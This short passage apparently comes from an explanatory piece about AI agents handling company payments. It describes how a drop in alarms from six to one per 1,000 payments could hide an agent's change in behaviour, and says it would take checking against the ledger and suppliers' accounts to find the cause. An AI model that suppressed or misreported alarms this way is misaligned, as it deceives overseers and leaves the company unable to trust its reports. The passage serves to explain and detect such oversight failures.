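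The company might not notice the change. Alarms would drop from six to one per 1,000 payments, as they would if the new model made fewer mistakes. To find out why they dropped, someone would have to compare a sample of payments with records the agent did not write, such as the ledger and the suppliers' own accounts.
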